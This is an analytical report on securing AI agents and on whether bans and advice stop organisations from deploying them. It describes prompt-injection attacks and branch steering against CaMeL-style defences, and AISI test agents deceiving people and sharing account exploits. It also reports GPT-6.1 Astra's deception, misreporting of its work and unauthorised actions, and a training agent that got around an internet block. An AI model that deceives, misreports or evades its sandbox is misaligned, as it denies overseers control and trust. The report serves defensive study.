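The 8 per cent rate (10 of 122 runs) is not an estimate of how often a company's agents would do this, because AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and the task was itself an attack. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. AISI does not know to what extent the agents thought the exercise was fictional. The test shows that these models can deceive real people without being told to, but it gives little idea of how often they would do so in a purchasing office, where the goal is easy and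 requires no attack.

Some ordinary deployments resemble the test more closely. A company that uses an agent to look for weaknesses in its own network may well give it security tools, an internet connection and a hard problem. The delay in detecting the incident is also relevant to such a company. AISI contained the incident within an hour of discovering it, but the actions had begun on 25 July, and general security monitoring, which wasn't built to watch the agents, raised the alarm on 28 July. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and it will require a reason for internet access instead of granting it by default.

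### Designs that keep untrusted data from steering actions

A more ambitious approach accepts that the model will confuse instructions with data and arranges the system so that the confusion matters less. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, building on an idea of Simon Willison's. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its parts, which in the purchasing office would work like this:

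1. A buyer asks for 40 circuit-breaker seals from the cheapest supplier, for at most £500. A *privileged* model sees only this request and the list of tools. It writes a short program that opens the quotes, extracts each price, and orders from the cheapest supplier if the price is low enough.
2. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads the quotes and returns the prices. The privileged model never sees the quotes.
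3. A special interpreter runs the program. It keeps track of where every value came from and blocks any tool call that breaks the company's rules, such as a payment to an account number taken from a quote.

If a quote contains a hidden instruction to change the supplier's bank details, it has no effect because the program has no step that changes bank details, and an attacker cannot add one by rewording the instruction. This protection differs in kind from GPT-5.5's zero, which means only that none of the attacks tried had worked.

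The hidden text can still corrupt the values that the program uses. It might make the quarantined model report a price of £1, which would send the order to the wrong supplier. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this *branch steering*, because the attacker influences which of the planned paths the agent takes. The company's rules may catch some of these attacks, but the agent that summarises threat reports for the duty officer could still omit a report without breaking any rule.

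Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL cut the average attack success rate across their five models from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent. The remaining successful attacks all happened when one agent passed outside text to another. The first agent treated the text as data but included it in its request to the second, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, that such a team of agents always has this vulnerability if any of its tools returns untrusted data. A power company that connected protected agents from different vendors could therefore end up with an unprotected system. Sending data between agents through a separate channel removed the vulnerability, and no attack in the test then succeeded.

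The loss in task completion is large. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly at Microsoft, puts it at up to 30 per cent for CaMeL and a similar system on AgentDojo. On a separate benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues measured an average loss of 21.6 percentage points with CaMeL, but 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The separate channel reduced completion by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest. If the pattern holds, these losses will shrink as models improve.

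Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison also overstates how much usefulness an agent loses to safeguards. It lets the unprotected agent take every action it proposes, as if a person would approve them all, but counts the protected agent as failing whenever it needs approval. Real agents ask people to approve consequential actions, and a system that tracks its data can ask less often because it can identify which actions are safe under its rules. In their tests, basic tracking cut the number of approvals by up to a third without reducing the number of tasks completed.

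Some tasks do not fit this design. If the user writes "do everything on the list in this email", the steps are in the untrusted data, and the privileged model cannot plan them without reading that data. Kolluri and colleagues let their agent ask the user to vouch for the whole email, so that a list of ten tasks needs one approval instead of ten, but this helps only if the user reads the email.

Agents that operate a screen are even harder to protect, because the planner has to prepare for whatever might appear on the screen. Foerster and colleagues' plans for such agents averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. Their agents kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. Rules about tool calls are also less useful here, because a click can close a window or delete a file.

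These results weaken the AI Now Institute's case but do not refute it. The institute may be right that developers cannot fix the flaw in the model, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) still lists the separation of instructions from data as an open research problem. CaMeL shows that a system can block an important class of attacks even if that flaw remains. But both studies that extend CaMeL come from teams with members at the AI Sequrity Company, and both tested it on benchmarks. The agent with the strongest protection also completes fewer tasks.

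### What people catch when they approve actions

A person may still stop an action that the other safeguards let through. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of the permission prompts in its coding agent. Most of those requests are probably harmless, and an attentive reviewer would approve them too, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. Finding out whether people are paying attention requires showing them dangerous requests.

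Anthropic compared how well testers and an automatic classifier blocked disguised dangerous commands, according to the blog Hyrax. The testers blocked 143 of 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. Their rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, and did not get worse as the session went on.

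Anthropic used these figures to justify replacing most manual approval with the classifier, so independent replication would be welcome. The classifier's 89 per cent figure also applies only to a particular set of commands. Milanov and Khlaaf's attack worked on agents that approved most commands themselves, and an attacker can study a classifier in ways they cannot study an employee. Still, catching one in seven is very low for manual approval, which official guidance reserves for the riskiest actions.

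*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared approval of each action, automated review, and rules that users wrote in advance. According to the summary by Salerno, Gao and colleagues in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), the experiment's 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. The users' own rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and participants approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent asked.

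Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Practitioners examined a request more closely when the task was important or the action had serious consequences. Their scrutiny also depended on how much they trusted the agent and how much time they had. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so an agent should not take it as evidence that the user is satisfied.

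User review fails partly because approval prompts are poor. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. For example, a user asked to approve running a script usually cannot see its contents. All 290 reports describe failures, so they do not show how many failures careful users prevented.

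People seem to pay more attention when the agent asks rarely and about something they can understand. Hyrax cites another Anthropic figure, that users reject 39 per cent of the plans an agent proposes before starting work. They may reject a plan because they would rather do the job another way, so the figure does not measure how much danger they catch. But users who reject that many plans are unlikely to be approving the rest by reflex.

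The most detailed comparison of people with and without an agent is about manipulation. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built imitation shopping, social media and video sites with sixteen "dark patterns", designs that push users into choices they would not otherwise make. They first tested six agents that operate a screen. The agents seldom recognised a manipulation, and some carried on even when they did. Two noted a pre-ticked box that would share the user's information, but left it ticked because unticking it was not part of the task.

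Tang and colleagues then had 22 people do eight tasks alone and watch recordings of OpenAI's Operator, the most cautious of the six, doing eight others. The participants could stop the recording if they objected. With the agent, people avoided the manipulation more often on ten of the sixteen designs, equally often on four and less often on two. In the first test, Operator had paused to ask the user about five designs:

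| Design | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by people overseeing Operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful setting already selected | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Relevant information disguised | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

These were also the five designs on which people overseeing the agent did worst. Operator asked at the right moments, but many people agreed to something they should have refused. Some thought compulsory registration was normal, and no confirmation prompt would have corrected that belief.

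Oversight helped mainly because people stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, often without noticing the manipulation themselves. They also looked less at the rest of the page. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." The commander Davidovic describes has the same difficulty with targets that an agent has left out.

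The study is small and its agents are now old. Only about eleven people saw each design in each condition, so one person could change a result by nine percentage points. Participants also had only eight recordings to watch, which may be why they did so much better than Anthropic's testers, some of whom had already answered fifty prompts. The volunteer who refused the malicious code in the AISI incident was reviewing a stranger's work, and so had more reason to be suspicious than an employee who approves requests from an agent that has usually been right.

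### Failures without an attacker

Deployers might hope that better models will make safeguards less important. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, without any attackers. The Princeton team used two benchmarks, one of general research tasks and one of customer service, and ran each task five times. They also reworded instructions, introduced technical faults and changed data formats.

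They measure reliability separately from accuracy, with twelve metrics in four groups. Consistency is whether the agent does the same thing each time. Robustness is whether it copes with changed conditions, and predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. Safety, in their narrow sense, combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how much harm the violations cause.

The measure of consistent outcomes shows why accuracy is not enough. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is (2*p* − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose one agent succeeds in 80 per cent of its attempts at every task, while another always succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks and always fails on the rest. Both are 80 per cent accurate, but the first scores 0.36 for consistency and the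 second scores 1. A company can learn which tasks not to give the second agent, but the first might fail at any task on any day.

Over the two years, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately on customer service tasks and barely on the general tasks. Consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with technical faults, but many still had trouble when someone reworded the request. But recent models judged their own confidence better and broke far fewer rules. Serious violations were rare, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

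Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an average would hide a rare disaster. They tested each benchmark with only one kind of scaffolding and used a language model to judge rule violations, so the exact scores deserve less weight than the direction of the trend. Their tasks also have little in common with running a power station. For a high-stakes deployer, one successful trial of an agent is poor evidence about its next attempt at the same task. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent which succeeds 90 per cent of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

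### From one task to a thousand

Small failure rates add up over ordinary tasks, just as they do over repeated attacks on a filter. Suppose an agent causes a serious failure in 0.1 per cent of its tasks, independently of one another. The chance of at least one failure in 1,000 tasks is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If a safeguard cuts the failure rate tenfold, to 0.01 per cent, that chance falls to about 10 per cent. This is a large improvement, but a company that trusts the safer agent with 10,000 tasks again faces about a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure.

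Independence is only a rough assumption even for accidents. An agent that misreads one supplier's date format will probably misread every quote from that supplier. When failures cluster like this, months with no failures and months with many are both more likely than the formula gives, so a trial period without failures is less reassuring than it looks.

The average success rate of attacks in testing is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who can retry. If 0.1 per cent of possible wordings get past an agent's defences, an attacker who tries 5,000 different wordings has a better than 99 per cent chance of finding one that works. They may be able to do this on their own copy of the product, where the target sees none of the failed attempts. The wording they find is then likely to work on the target, however low the average rate was. If defences improve so that only a tenth as many wordings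 work, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts, which may take only more computing time. Retrying helps much less against a design such as CaMeL, where no wording can add a step to the agent's plan, though the attacker can still look for one that corrupts a value the plan uses.

Agents can also learn from earlier attempts without an outside attacker. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The 122 runs were therefore not independent of one another.

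Limits on access are less sensitive to repeated attacks and to the agent's failure rate. If the purchasing system blocks the agent from spending more than £500 a day, the limit is the same however many times an attacker tries, and the company can work out its largest possible daily loss from bad orders without knowing how often the agent fails. An agent that switches breakers on the grid is harder to limit this way, because a single action within its permissions could black out a town.

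## Whether advice, bans and refusals change what organisations do

If no safeguard can make an agent safe enough, the public is protected only if the operator decides not to use it. This may be the case for an agent that switches breakers. People who favour mitigation predict that organisations will deploy agents even when advised not to. Several recent cases test this prediction, with the pressure on organisations ranging from an analyst's recommendation to a law.

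The evidence over-represents cases where advice or bans failed. A broken ban can become news, but a company that follows a warning and doesn't install an agent rarely tells anyone. Most cases also lack a comparison with what organisations would have done without the advice.

### Advice to block AI browsers

In December 2025, the technology research and advisory firm Gartner recommended that companies block AI browsers, which have a built-in assistant that can summarise pages and carry out tasks on websites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists prompt injection, stolen passwords and expensive mistaken purchases among the firm's reasons. Gartner also worried that employees would tell the browser to complete their cyber security training.

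Gartner's report called on companies to block AI browsers "for now", until they could manage the risks. Thurrott's *Gartner* quotes stronger wording, that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future". The firm also recommended risk assessments and strict policies, according to HKU's *Gartner* (2025), a University of Hong Kong notice. Companies that ignored the call for a block therefore still had other advice they could follow.

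There seems to be no public count of how many companies blocked the browsers. Gartner directed its advice at security chiefs, who can block a program on every company laptop without persuading each employee, though employees can still open the browser on a phone.

### Bans on OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026. It runs commands on its user's computer and connects to their other services. Several organisations restricted it within weeks.

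| Who imposed the restriction | What it covered | Where the information comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jason Grad, for his start-up's 20 employees | Company hardware and work-linked accounts | Grad's message to staff, quoted by *WIRED* |
| An executive at Meta, for his team | Regular work laptops, with a threat of dismissal | The executive's own account to *WIRED* |
| Naver, Kakao and Danggeun, South Korean technology companies | Use of OpenClaw at the company | Press reports |
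| China's industry ministry | Banks, state-owned enterprises and government agencies | A security company's blog |

The *WIRED* reporting is summarised in Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*. The Korean bans appear in the OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026), a machine-written summary of news coverage. The Chinese case comes from Adversa AI's *OpenClaw proved high-agency AI works*, which argues that companies need a security strategy instead of a ban. Adversa AI sells AI security, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

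These cases show that organisations sometimes ban an agent quickly, but not whether their staff obey. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that in late February, after the warning at Meta, Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at the company's "superintelligence" lab, described how OpenClaw had suddenly begun mass-deleting her messages. It is unclear whether she breached the ban, because the executive had warned only his own team about regular work laptops, and Yue may have used another machine. But if someone whose job is AI safety tries the agent anyway, a warning probably does little to curb other employees' curiosity.

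China restricted OpenClaw, but other parts of the state encouraged its use. According to Adversa AI, local governments in Shenzhen, Wuxi and Hefei offered businesses up to 5 million yuan to build OpenClaw applications. A private company could reasonably conclude that the authorities objected to OpenClaw in banks and ministries but wanted more of it elsewhere. Organisations receive similarly conflicting messages wherever a government advises them to use agents only for low-risk tasks while also promoting AI.

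### Surveys of unsanctioned use

Surveys suggest that employees often use AI without permission, but the best-known ones come from companies that sell related products. Microsoft and LinkedIn, in their *2024 Work Trend Index*, surveyed 31,000 people in 31 countries and reported that 78 per cent of those who used AI at work brought their own tools. Microsoft sells AI tools that employers can approve instead. Many employers also had no rule on AI at the time, so bringing a tool did not necessarily break a ban.

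Gillespie and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Melbourne study run with the consultancy KPMG, which advises companies on AI. Almost half of the employees who used AI admitted to using it in ways that broke their employer's policies. People tend to under-report rule-breaking, so the true share could be higher.

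Both surveys cover AI of every kind, which at the time mostly meant chatbots. They are good evidence that a ban will not keep AI off employees' laptops, but much weaker evidence about agents in control rooms. An agent that switches breakers has to be connected to the control system, which normally takes a budget and other people's permission. Employees should therefore break a ban on high-stakes use less often than a ban on AI browsers. Coding agents are an exception, because one employee can install them and they may reach important systems.

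The time AI saves can make it tempting to get around a ban. A US defence official told DefenseScoop that, with a personal Claude subscription at home, they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, but did not say whether this included government work (Vincent, 2026). The article, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, is about a much larger attempt to stop people from using Claude.

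### A supplier's refusal

A supplier can go beyond advice by refusing to sell. Anthropic tried to impose this kind of limit on the US defence department in 2026. Its Claude models had been on classified government networks since June 2024, and by February 2026 Claude was the only AI model on the military's classified systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's AI safeguards row*.

The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic asked for two exceptions, which Harris and Cho describe in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. It objected to fully autonomous weapons for now, because it did not think today's models were reliable enough. Its objection to mass surveillance of Americans was closer to permanent, because it considered such surveillance a violation of fundamental rights.

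The department refused and changed suppliers. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defence Secretary Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually applies to companies tied to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced a partnership with the department at about the same time, according to The News International's *AI safety battle*. By 1 May, the department had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems.

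Anthropic's refusal therefore kept its own models out of the two uses, but it could not prevent the department from using other companies' models for them. There is no public evidence that the department has used any model for either purpose. It demanded the freedom to decide for itself, and Anthropic's competitors granted it, reportedly agreeing to drop their safeguards before the dispute became public. A refusal like Anthropic's can prevent a use only if the other capable suppliers also refuse, or if the customer can't do without the supplier that refuses.

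The two exceptions also left many uses uncovered. People familiar with Palantir's Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, told the BBC that before the department phased Claude out, the system fed satellite and drone data into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, republished by MyJoyOnline). This use is close to the selection and interpretation of information that Davidovic thinks militaries cannot justifiably hand to agents, and Anthropic's limits allowed it as long as the weapons were not fully autonomous.

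The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, described the restrictions more broadly in November, saying that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). "Well, who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" he asked. The two sides may be describing different versions of the terms, or Michael may be interpreting them broadly to make his case.

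### How long it took the Pentagon to stop

Hegseth's order to stop using Claude is a test of whether bans work. The order came from the top of a military hierarchy and set a six-month deadline that expired in late August. On 5 October, more than a month after the deadline, the department told the BBC that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products".

Accounts of the months in between conflict. Michael said on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the work had moved to other suppliers, and that the work on Maven had moved "months ago". But several people told the BBC that the department was still using Claude in late September for research, intelligence and military operations against Iran, and that Claude was embedded in Maven. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, later said that Claude was gone and that the change had not disrupted operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme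 que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Michael and Sankar both have reasons to describe the move as quick and smooth, and many of the BBC's sources were anonymous.

The extent of the ban is still a little uncertain. When asked in November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, Michael replied that it did not use Claude for "war activities", supply-chain work or the things Anthropic refuses to do. This denial is narrower than the October statement.

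By any of these accounts, a direct order took more than seven months to carry out. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University and a former defence official, told the BBC that such tools "are not just plug and play" and that removing them can be painful. The delay supports the claim that advice comes too late for organisations that already depend on an agent. It also gives advisers a reason to speak early, before a power company, for example, connects an agent to its control room.

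### What the refusal cost

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts and got opposite results. In August, a federal judge in California struck down one designation and Hegseth's order that defence contractors stop doing business with Anthropic, finding that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation two to one, so the department may still exclude Claude. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable for military operations. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not that kind of risk under the law. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

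If the majority's view stands, other suppliers will know that limiting how their products are used can get them excluded from defence work. Anthropic could afford exclusion because its defence contract was worth up to $200 million, while its annualised revenue was $14 billion in February and more than $47 billion in May. A start-up with one large military customer would find it much harder to insist on such limits.

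Outside defence, the government's attempt to stop the use of Claude largely failed. The California court suspended the president's order within a month. In October, the agency that handles federal purchasing announced a new discount for Claude, and Anthropic says around 500 federal, state and local government organisations now use it, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*.

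The threat of lost contracts changed some companies' behaviour. Harris and Cho cite early reports that some defence contractors stopped using Claude after Hegseth's announcement, while others waited to see how the dispute would end. Those that stopped did so before any court had ruled on Anthropic's argument that the law applied only to their work on defence contracts. A government could use the same pressure to get contractors to keep agents away from dangerous equipment, though in this case the government used it against a supplier that had asked for limits.

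### A developer holds back a model

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had designed to do more complex work with less human help and had planned to launch in ChatGPT and Codex in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always report accurately what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It also went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, and calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

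A developer that withholds a model does not have to rely on other organisations to comply. OpenAI did not need to persuade thousands of companies not to use GPT-6.1, because none of them could get it.

The decision also involved enough of a sacrifice to be more than a gesture. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off. OpenAI had reduced "laziness", the tendency to give up on hard tasks, and had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Persistence makes a model less annoying to use, but a model that never gives up may look for a way around a refused permission.

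Still, OpenAI's restraint only delayed a release. Seven weeks later, on 17 November, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The launch coverage does not make clear how the new model performs on the two evaluations. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models after an agent in training got around a block on internet access, and it resumed after cutting the models off from the internet. In both cases OpenAI stopped, changed something and continued, which is how "not yet" should work if the changes were good enough.

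Customers had other agents throughout, including the earlier GPT-6 Astra, so the decision probably did little to reduce organisations' use of agents. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold back. It was under scrutiny for several security incidents, and customers do not want an agent that misreports its work. The case shows that a developer will delay a product with faults that its customers would notice. A developer has less reason to hold back an agent that serves a power company well but exposes its neighbours to a small chance of disaster.

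### City bans on facial recognition

Advice and commercial pressure leave the final choice with the organisation. A legal ban is stronger. Some US cities have banned their police from using facial recognition, software that matches a photograph of a face against a database. San Francisco did so in 2019 and Austin in 2020.

Some officers in cities that bar facial recognition asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. *These cities bar facial recognition tech. Police still found ways to access it* (MacMillan, 2024, *Washington Post*) cites documents from public records requests. Austin officers received the results of at least 13 searches after the city's ban. San Francisco police made at least five requests, none of which produced a match. A spokesman said the department had not authorised them.

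Austin's ban seems to have prevented most searches, even though some officers broke it. New York's police, who may use the technology, counted 9,850 search requests in 2019. New York has roughly nine times as many people as Austin, so at the same rate Austin would have had more than 1,000 requests a year. Austin had thirteen known searches in about four years. The records may miss informal requests, and Austin might never have used the technology as much as New York did.

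New Orleans had a more serious workaround. The city banned facial recognition in 2020 and relaxed the ban in 2022 to allow searches in investigations of violent crime, with checks on their use. The *Washington Post* reported in 2025 that, from 2023, a private group with more than 200 cameras ran live facial recognition and sent alerts to officers' phones. The alerts contributed to dozens of arrests. The police chief paused the alerts shortly before the story appeared.

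In each city, officers got the banned capability from someone the ban did not cover. A power company under a ban on agents could do the same by hiring a contractor that uses one. A workable ban would have to cover the company's use of an agent's results as well as its own staff's use of agents. The AI Now Institute's recommendation about outputs that inform security decisions partly does this.

Discovery depended on reporters using public records laws. A private utility usually has no comparable duty to release documents, so a ban on agents would need inspectors or compulsory reports.

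### The postponed duties in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest law that bears on the dispute, but it mostly requires mitigation. Companies may use AI for purposes the Act classes as "high-risk", including as safety components in the running of critical infrastructure, if they meet duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover Maven or much else that worries opponents of agents.

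Nobody can say whether companies obey the high-risk duties, because the duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (*National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready.

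The effort that went into delaying the duties suggests that companies expected to have to comply, so the postponement does not show that they would have ignored them. But a power company deciding in 2026 whether to use an agent now has more than a year before the Act's main safeguards apply to it, and it has just seen one deadline pushed back.

### Evidence from needle exchanges

Public health researchers have studied harm reduction for decades. Needle exchanges, for example, aim to stop HIV and hepatitis C from spreading through shared needles, but critics have long feared that free needles would encourage more people to inject.

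Aspinall and colleagues (2014) pooled earlier studies in *Are needle and syringe programmes associated with a reduction in HIV transmission among people who inject drugs*. People who used the programmes had a 34 per cent lower rate of HIV infection than those who did not, though the margin of error just included no effect. In the six better studies, the rate was 58 per cent lower, with a margin of error from 19 to 78 per cent. None of the studies was a randomised trial. People who use the programmes may be more careful than others, which would exaggerate the benefit, or they may inject more often, which would hide it.

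The evidence on hepatitis C is weaker. A Cochrane review by Platt and colleagues (2017), *Needle syringe programmes and opioid substitution therapy for preventing hepatitis C transmission in people who inject drugs*, found no clear effect overall from programmes that supplied plenty of needles. In Europe, these programmes were associated with a 76 per cent reduction in transmission.

Wodak and Cooney's 2004 evidence review for the World Health Organization found no convincing evidence that syringe exchanges cause major unintended harm, such as more people starting to inject, which was the critics' main fear. *Syringe exchange programs and harm reduction* (Packham, 2022), however, compared changes in US counties where an exchange opened with changes in counties that had none, and found that new HIV diagnoses fell by up to 18 per cent but opioid deaths rose. Exchanges often open where a drug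 problem is already getting worse, and the comparison may not fully remove that influence. The result is still a serious warning that reducing one danger can leave another untouched or increase it. Similarly, a sandbox that protects a company's own network from an agent would increase other dangers if it made managers comfortable giving the agent a more dangerous job.

### Evidence from abstinence education

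Sex education provides a more direct test of saying only "do not". Abstinence-only programmes teach young people not to have sex and leave out contraception or mention only its failures. *Sexual abstinence only programmes to prevent HIV infection in high income countries* (Underhill, Montgomery and Operario, 2007) reviewed 13 trials with almost 16,000 young Americans. Overall, the programmes did not change whether participants had sex or whether they used condoms.

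Trenholm and colleagues (2007) found much the same in the largest US government evaluation, *Impacts of Four Title V, Section 510 Abstinence Education Programs*. They randomly assigned about 2,000 pupils to an abstinence programme or to their school's usual classes. Four to six years later, 49 per cent of each group had never had sex. Pupils in the programme were no less likely to use a condom, so the advice seems to have been useless rather than harmful.

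At least one abstinence-only programme has worked. Jemmott, Jemmott and Fong (2010) tested it with 662 African American pupils aged about 12 in *Efficacy of a Theory-Based Abstinence-Only Intervention Over 24 Months*. Two years later, an estimated 33.5 per cent of the pupils who took it had had sex, compared with 48.5 per cent of those who took general health classes. The programme encouraged pupils to wait until they were ready, rather than until marriage, and did not disparage condoms. The way an adviser says "do not" may therefore matter a good deal, and advice to wait may persuade people who would reject being told never to do something.

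"Abstinence-plus" programmes, which teach that abstinence is safest and then explain how to use condoms, are the nearest match to a fallback recommendation. In a second review, Underhill, Operario and Montgomery (2007) examined 39 trials of these programmes with about 38,000 young people. They found that the programme reduced at least one kind of risky sexual behaviour in 23 of the trials, and they saw no sign that teaching about condoms encouraged sex. Most of the results are self-reported.

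Pupils heard both messages, and many of the programmes still worked. This is evidence against the claim that officials should drop "do not deploy" because it makes their advice on safeguards less effective, and against the opposite worry that advice on safeguards cancels the advice to abstain.

### Why organisations are different

The two kinds of programme reached people at different stages. Most of the pupils had not yet had sex, while people who visit a needle exchange already inject. A waterworks that has never used an agent is like the pupils, and the Pentagon, with Claude embedded in Maven, was closer to the people who already inject. Anyone who cites needle exchanges to show that all advice should be about safeguards is assuming that most organisations are already committed to using agents.

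Unlike a teenager deciding whether to follow advice, an organisation is made up of many people, who may not all follow the same decision. A company's board can accept a recommendation while an engineer quietly ignores it. When Hegseth ordered the department to stop using Claude, people in it kept using it. Advisers therefore need to reach both whoever controls the budget and whoever controls the network, who are often different people.

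Governments also have powers over organisations that clinics and schools do not have over people. A regulator can inspect a utility, fine it or withdraw its licence. Customers can sue it, and the state can refuse it contracts. People who inject drugs already face criminal penalties in many countries and often continue, partly because they are dependent. A utility's managers have lawyers to advise them and salaries and reputations to protect, so they should respond more to a credible penalty. The poor results of abstinence-only classes are therefore weak evidence against an enforced ban, though they are better evidence against advice that organisations can ignore.

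Researchers know roughly how many infections a needle exchange prevents because clinics can test blood and health services count the infections. No one keeps a comparable count of AI agents in control rooms or of the damage they cause. A regulator could start one by requiring each utility to report which systems its agents can change.

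## Whether "do not deploy" is coherent advice to those who will deploy

Suppose a power company is short of engineers. Its board accepts the official advice that an agent should not switch breakers on the grid, but connects one anyway. An official might then urge the company to install safeguards, such as an engineer's approval for every command, a limit on which breakers the agent can reach, and a monitor that does not rely on the agent's own reports. But the official still thinks the company should have no agent at all. Whether the official can consistently hold both views depends on how "ought" works, which philosophers were studying decades before AI agents existed.

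A *contrary-to-duty obligation* is a duty that applies only if someone breaks another duty. For example, you should not hurt a friend, but if you do, you should apologise. This is easy to understand in conversation but hard to express in *deontic logic*, the formal study of words such as "ought" and "may". Roderick Chisholm published the best-known version of the problem in 1963. McNamara notes in *Supplement to Deontic Logic* (2010) that many people consider it the most challenging puzzle in the field.

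### A contradiction from four reasonable statements

Chisholm wrote about a man who ought to help his neighbours, and who ought to tell them he is coming only if he goes. With the power company in his place, the four statements are:

1. The company ought not to deploy the agent.
2. It ought to be that, if the company does not deploy the agent, it does not install the agent's safeguards.
3. If the company deploys the agent, it ought to install the safeguards.
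4. The company deploys the agent.

The rule against needless safeguards exists because they cost money and add another connection to the control system. All four statements could easily be true.

In standard deontic logic, O means "it ought to be that", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". Let *d* stand for "the company deploys the agent" and *s* for "the company installs the safeguards". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* derives a contradiction from a similar example about a broken promise, and the same steps work here:

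| Line | Formula | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | O¬*d* | Statement 1 |
| 2 | O(¬*d* → ¬*s*) | Statement 2 |
| 3 | *d* → O*s* | Statement 3 |
| 4 | *d* | Statement 4 |
| 5 | O¬*s* | Lines 1 and 2, by the rule that O(A → B) and OA together give OB |
| 6 | O*s* | Lines 3 and 4, by ordinary "if … then" reasoning |
| 7 | O*s* ∧ O¬*s* | Lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | ¬(O*s* ∧ O¬*s*) | Axiom D, which rules out conflicting obligations |

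Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other because of how this system defines O: OA is true if A holds in every ideal version of events. In every ideal version, the company has neither an agent nor safeguards for one. The official's advice is about the less than ideal versions, which the system cannot rank.

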